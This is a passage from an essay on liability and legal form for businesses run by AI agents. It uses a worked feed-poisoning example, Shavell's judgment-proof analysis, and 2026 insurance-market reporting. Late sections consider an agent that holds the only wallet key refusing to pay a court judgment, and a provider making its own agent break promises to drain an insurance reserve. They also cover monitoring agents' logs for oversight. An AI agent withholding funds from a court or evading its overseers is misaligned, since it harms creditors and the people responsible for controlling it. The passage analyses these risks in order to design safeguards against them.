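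In an algorithmic corporation, the digital certificate on the sale makes the sale the corporation's act, and Greta again gets $200,000. She would then argue that Tomas had put too little money into a business that could poison a herd. Arbel and colleagues want courts to accept this argument readily, but it failed against the New York taxi owner.

| Arrangement | Who owns the $200,000? | Who acts? | Who pays Greta, in order? | Who can call the manager to account? | What is untested |
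|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deity's endowment | The endowment | The agent, in the manager's name | The endowment, perhaps only from income; then the manager, if he promised to | A next friend, if a court finds somebody with an interest | Harm done in trade; an endowment with no worshippers |
| Trust, English rule | The trustee | The agent, for the trustee | The trustee, up to $1,000,000, of which it reclaims $200,000 | A beneficiary or enforcer | A purpose trust for a business run by software |
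| Trust, West Virginia rule | The trustee | The agent, for the trustee | The fund, $200,000; then the trustee, if at fault | A beneficiary or enforcer | The same |
| Ship | Tomas | The agent, in place of captain and crew | The wallet, $200,000 less costs; then Tomas, up to $700,000 | Tomas | Arrest of a wallet, which would need a statute |
| Limited liability company | The company | The agent, for the company | The company, $200,000; then Tomas, if he misused it or was careless | The members, or a liquidator | Little, unless the company has no members |
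| Argentine automated company | The company | The agent, for the company | The company, $200,000; then a responsible party, to an unknown extent | Shareholders, if any, or a liquidator | Everything, since the bill is not law |
| Algorithmic corporation | The corporation | AIs that hold its keys | The corporation, $200,000; then Tomas, if at fault or if he put in too little | Tomas, or a court | Everything, since no country has adopted it |

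In most rows Greta loses about $800,000. She does better only where someone with money outside the wallet is liable for the debt, namely the trustee under the English rule or Tomas in the case of the ship. The choice of legal person still matters to her if Tomas goes bankrupt, since a company or an endowment would keep the wallet from his personal creditors.

### Why a small fund buys too little care

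The size of the fund also affects how likely the accident is. Suppose laboratory tests cost $30,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1,000,000 loss from 10 to 5 per cent. They prevent $50,000 of harm a year on average, so they are worth buying. But the business can lose only its $200,000, so the tests save it just $10,000 a year on average, and it does not buy them.

Nadia's cheap batteries raised the same problem, which Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He showed that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Suppose a party with assets *w* might cause harm *h*, must pay for any harm it causes, and cares only about its average costs. Society should want it to minimise the cost of precautions plus the probability of an accident times *h*. If *w* is below *h*, the party will instead minimise the cost of precautions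 plus the probability times *w*.

| Money at risk | Average yearly cost without tests | Average yearly cost with tests | Does the business buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | No |
| $600,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | It makes no difference |
| $900,000 | $90,000 | $75,000 | Yes |
| $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 | Yes |

The fund would therefore have to reach $600,000 before the tests paid for themselves. In the $900,000 row, Tomas trades in his own name and could lose his house. The result is the same whether he or the agent decides about the tests, as long as whoever decides counts only the money at risk.

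These figures assume that the $30,000 does not come out of the fund, a simplification that Shavell also makes and mentions in a footnote. If the fund pays for the tests, less money is left for Greta to win, so a small part of their cost falls on her and the threshold drops to $570,000.

The fund a business needs before it will buy the tests falls much further, to $300,000, if the seller is liable only for carelessness. A business that buys the tests then owes nothing even if the feed turns out to be toxic, so it compares $30,000 for the tests with a 10 per cent chance of losing its whole fund. Shavell found that the problem is generally milder under a negligence rule for this reason. A reply, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability produces more care than negligence if precautions cost money. That does not happen with these numbers, because the business still needs $570,000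 under strict liability. But the finding is a reason not to rely on the negligence rule everywhere.

With a fund of $400,000, a negligence rule would also leave farmers better off as a group, because their average uncompensated loss would be $50,000 a year instead of $60,000 under strict liability. But the farmer who suffered the loss would get nothing, whereas strict liability would give her the $400,000.

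A small fund also leads people to start businesses that they should not. Tomas's business earns $60,000 a year before accidents and precautions. Without tests, it does an average of $100,000 of damage a year. Testing would reduce the total cost, including the tests, to $80,000. The business does more harm than good either way, but Tomas keeps it open because his own losses average only $20,000 a year, which leaves him a comfortable profit.

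### Capital, insurance and the owner's own money

A legislature could require the business to have a minimum amount of capital before registering it. If the minimum were $600,000, the business would be willing to buy the tests, and at $1,000,000 Greta would also be sure of full payment. Shavell objects that such a rule shuts out people who could pay for the harm they are likely to do, but not for the worst harm they might do. A more profitable rival of Tomas's, with $150,000 in the bank, might easily afford $80,000 a year for tests and expected damage, yet never raise $1,000,000.

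By the time Shavell wrote, most American states had stopped requiring minimum capital from ordinary companies. Kentucky, for example, had abolished a minimum of $1,000. A new minimum for AI agents would also have to apply after registration, since an agent can spend its capital on grain the same day. The safest method is to keep the required sum in an account that the agent cannot use.

Compulsory insurance avoids shutting out a careful business with little capital. If the insurer can see whether the business tests its feed, a fair premium for $1,000,000 of cover is $100,000 a year without tests and $50,000 with them. It is now in the business's interest to spend $30,000 on tests, because they save $50,000 in premiums. Tests and insurance together would cost Tomas $80,000, which is more than the business earns, so he would raise his prices or close it.

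He would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because four-fifths of the premium would cover the $800,000 that he would never have to pay himself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the same point about the most advanced AI systems and argues that only a mandate can correct the problem. It cites strong evidence from environmental liability that firms with few assets behave this way, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

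If the insurer cannot see what precautions Tomas takes, it charges $75,000 whatever he does. The tests then save him nothing, and the business takes less care than it would with a large fund of its own at risk. Shavell's example was an electric company whose insurer cannot tell how well it trains the operators of its nuclear plant. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) compares the two remedies and finds that requiring insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe care. Both requirements may also keep some people with little money out of an activity.

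The third remedy is to make the owner pay. If Tomas were personally liable, $900,000 would be at risk and he would buy the tests. Shavell notes that extending liability to other people reduces risk to the extent that they have their own assets and can control whoever causes the harm. Tomas meets both conditions. The student Nadia paid to be her registered owner meets neither, and a small shareholder in a large company has no control. The company that built the AI model has plenty of money and can change the software, but it knows nothing about cattle feed and would have to charge every user for risks it could not judge.

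A regulation that requires feed sellers to test their feed would be simpler than any of these remedies. It would work well here because the regulator knows what the precaution is. But it would not make Tomas close a business that does more harm than good, or help a farmer who is poisoned despite the tests. For such a farmer, Shavell mentions the public funds that compensate people injured by uninsured drivers. In New Jersey, motor insurers contribute to the fund. Sellers that use AI agents could pay into a similar fund, though the careful ones would then be paying for the careless.

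### What insurers would cover in 2026

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it. Until recently, many businesses that used AI agents were probably covered without knowing it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reported in July that the vast majority of the risk from AI agents fell under "silent coverage", meaning ordinary policies that neither mentioned AI nor charged for it. About half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

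A policy that does not mention AI helps Greta only if the insurer agrees that it applies. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that insurers were split, that no clear standard existed, and that policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies. A feed seller would normally rely on general liability insurance when its product kills somebody's cows.

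*AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports an industry podcast interview with Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters. She said that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. She has a commercial reason to stress the problem, but the trade press describes the same trend. She also said that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. If that is right, insurers cannot use their existing checklists to tell careful businesses from careless ones, and Shavell's case for compulsory insurance depends on insurers being able to tell them apart.

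Insurers have begun to offer liability products specifically for AI, according to *Acting with AI* (2026), which gives a subsidiary of the reinsurer Munich Re as an example. It also warns of moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care, unless liability depends on checks such as whether the agent kept within its constraints. Harbor, a start-up in San Francisco, takes this idea further. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), it wants to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and back the remaining risk with its own money. It raised $10 million in October, enough to pay ten claims like Greta's if it spent the money on nothing else.

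Monitoring may be easier for software than for people. An agent can log every order, so an insurer might see at once that it had skipped a laboratory test, whereas nobody has a log of how attentively a nuclear operator was trained. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) works on turning such records into a price, by relating an agent's observable behaviour, and the customers exposed to it, to the losses an insurer should expect. A log is weaker evidence if the business can edit it, so Tomas's insurer would do better to get the test results directly from the laboratory. It would also want to know when he replaced the agent's AI model, since last year's good record would then belong to different software.

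Another approach removes the insurance company. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a scheme, already deployed on a public blockchain, in which the provider of an agent makes specific promises about the agent's conduct and sets money aside in a reserve. If the record of the agent's actions proves that it broke a promise, the reserve pays the user automatically. The system sometimes misses violations and, less often, finds violations that did not happen. It cannot judge anything subjective, and it can use only what the record contains, so it could establish that the agent never ordered a test but not that the feed killed the cows.

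A dishonest provider can also drain the reserve. If it knows how to make its own agent break a promise, it can do so in a session with itself and have the reserve paid to its own wallet before real customers file their claims. Anyone can see on the blockchain that the reserve is empty, which damages the provider's reputation, but that does little to deter an operator who can start again the next week under another name.

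*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer a large company billions of dollars of explicit cover for AI agents by 2030 if they cooperate to make agents safer. Until then, a strict insurance requirement would in effect let insurers decide which businesses could use an agent. That would be reasonable for a business selling feed that can kill a herd, but for a shop that sells printed maps, a modest deposit would protect customers at much lower cost.

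### Owning the wallet and holding the key

So far Greta has been able to collect the $200,000 because the examples have left out the fact that only the agent has the key to the wallet. Suppose a limited liability company owns the wallet, Greta wins her case and a liquidator takes over the company. The liquidator is now entitled to every dollar, but the blockchain accepts only payments signed with the key, whatever a judge has decided.

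A court can order a manager to pay, and can fine or jail one who is able to pay and refuses. But if Tomas never had a copy of the key to the agent's wallet, he cannot hand one over, and punishing him would not produce it. The liquidator could seize the server and have experts search it, but an operator can keep the key in a chip designed never to reveal it. Switching off the agent might leave the money in the wallet for good.

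Having the only key gives an agent control of the money but does not make it the owner, although some people conclude that it in effect does. A burglar with the only key to a stolen safe does not own what is in it. The better point in favour of their view is that software, unlike a safe, can read a judgment and decide to pay it. A well-trained agent may do that, but Greta would still depend on its training for her $200,000, and she could not know how it would behave until she had won her case.

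The business can solve this problem by arranging its money beforehand. Tomas could leave $20,000 in the agent's own wallet, enough for its daily purchases, and keep $180,000 with a bank or a licensed custodian that will obey a court. Then at most $20,000 could be out of reach. Alternatively, he could use a wallet with built-in rules. The agent could spend up to $5,000 a day alone, while any two of three key holders, say Tomas, the agent and an independent firm, could move the rest. If the agent refused to pay, Tomas and the firm could do so without it. Requiring two signatures also protects against theft, because a thief needs only one careless person to steal a single key, as happened at bZeroX when a developer gave up a key.

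Only someone with the private key can move bitcoin. Some coins pegged to the dollar have an issuer that can freeze them, so a court with power over the issuer can at least stop the money from moving.

A legislature could make this a condition of limited liability by extending the owners' protection only to money that a manager could pay out without the agent's help. If the $200,000 were locked in the wallet, Tomas would have to make up that sum himself, and a court has established ways to collect from him. The rule would be a small burden on an honest owner, because it requires only that somebody besides the software can open the account.

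### When the human only watches

Control of the keys is one sign of a difference between AI agents and the Hindu deities. A human being does everything in a deity's name, whereas in Tomas's business the software acts and the human being may only watch.

The law of endowments relies on there being a human decision for a court to examine. When Ramesh borrowed money for the temple roof, a court could ask whether the temple needed the loan, what he told the lender and where the money went. If a court asked Tomas why the business bought the cheap batch, he could truthfully answer that he had never heard of it, since the agent places four hundred orders a day. A court that judged Tomas only by his decisions would find that he did nothing wrong, because he made no decision about the purchase.

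The danger to the property also differs. A deity cannot waste its land, so the courts needed to protect it only from managers and outsiders. An AI agent can empty its own fund within hours by mistake, so the manager has to protect the fund from the agent itself.

The reversal is less complete if the legal person is the fund or the company rather than the AI. The fund, like a deity, then cannot act for itself, and its manager has passed the work to software, much as a shebait may employ a priest to perform the rites and seldom visit the temple. The shebait remains responsible for the worship, and failing to watch the priest is no excuse. On this view, Tomas is a manager with software as his assistant, and a court can hold him to the ordinary duty to supervise.

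The comparison holds only if Tomas can dismiss the agent, as a shebait can dismiss a bad priest. A shebait can also keep up with a priest's work, whereas Tomas, like Nadia, cannot approve every order. He can still decide in advance which goods the agent may buy without a test, and act on complaints.

Suppose two farmers write on Monday to report sick cows, and the agent delivers Greta's feed on Thursday. If Tomas reads the messages on Monday and does nothing, he has made a decision that a court can judge, and Greta has a claim against him personally for the $800,000 that the fund cannot pay. If he doesn't open them until Friday, he can say that he did not know. The statute would have to require him to read complaints promptly, or to pay somebody who will, because otherwise his safest course would be to leave them unread.
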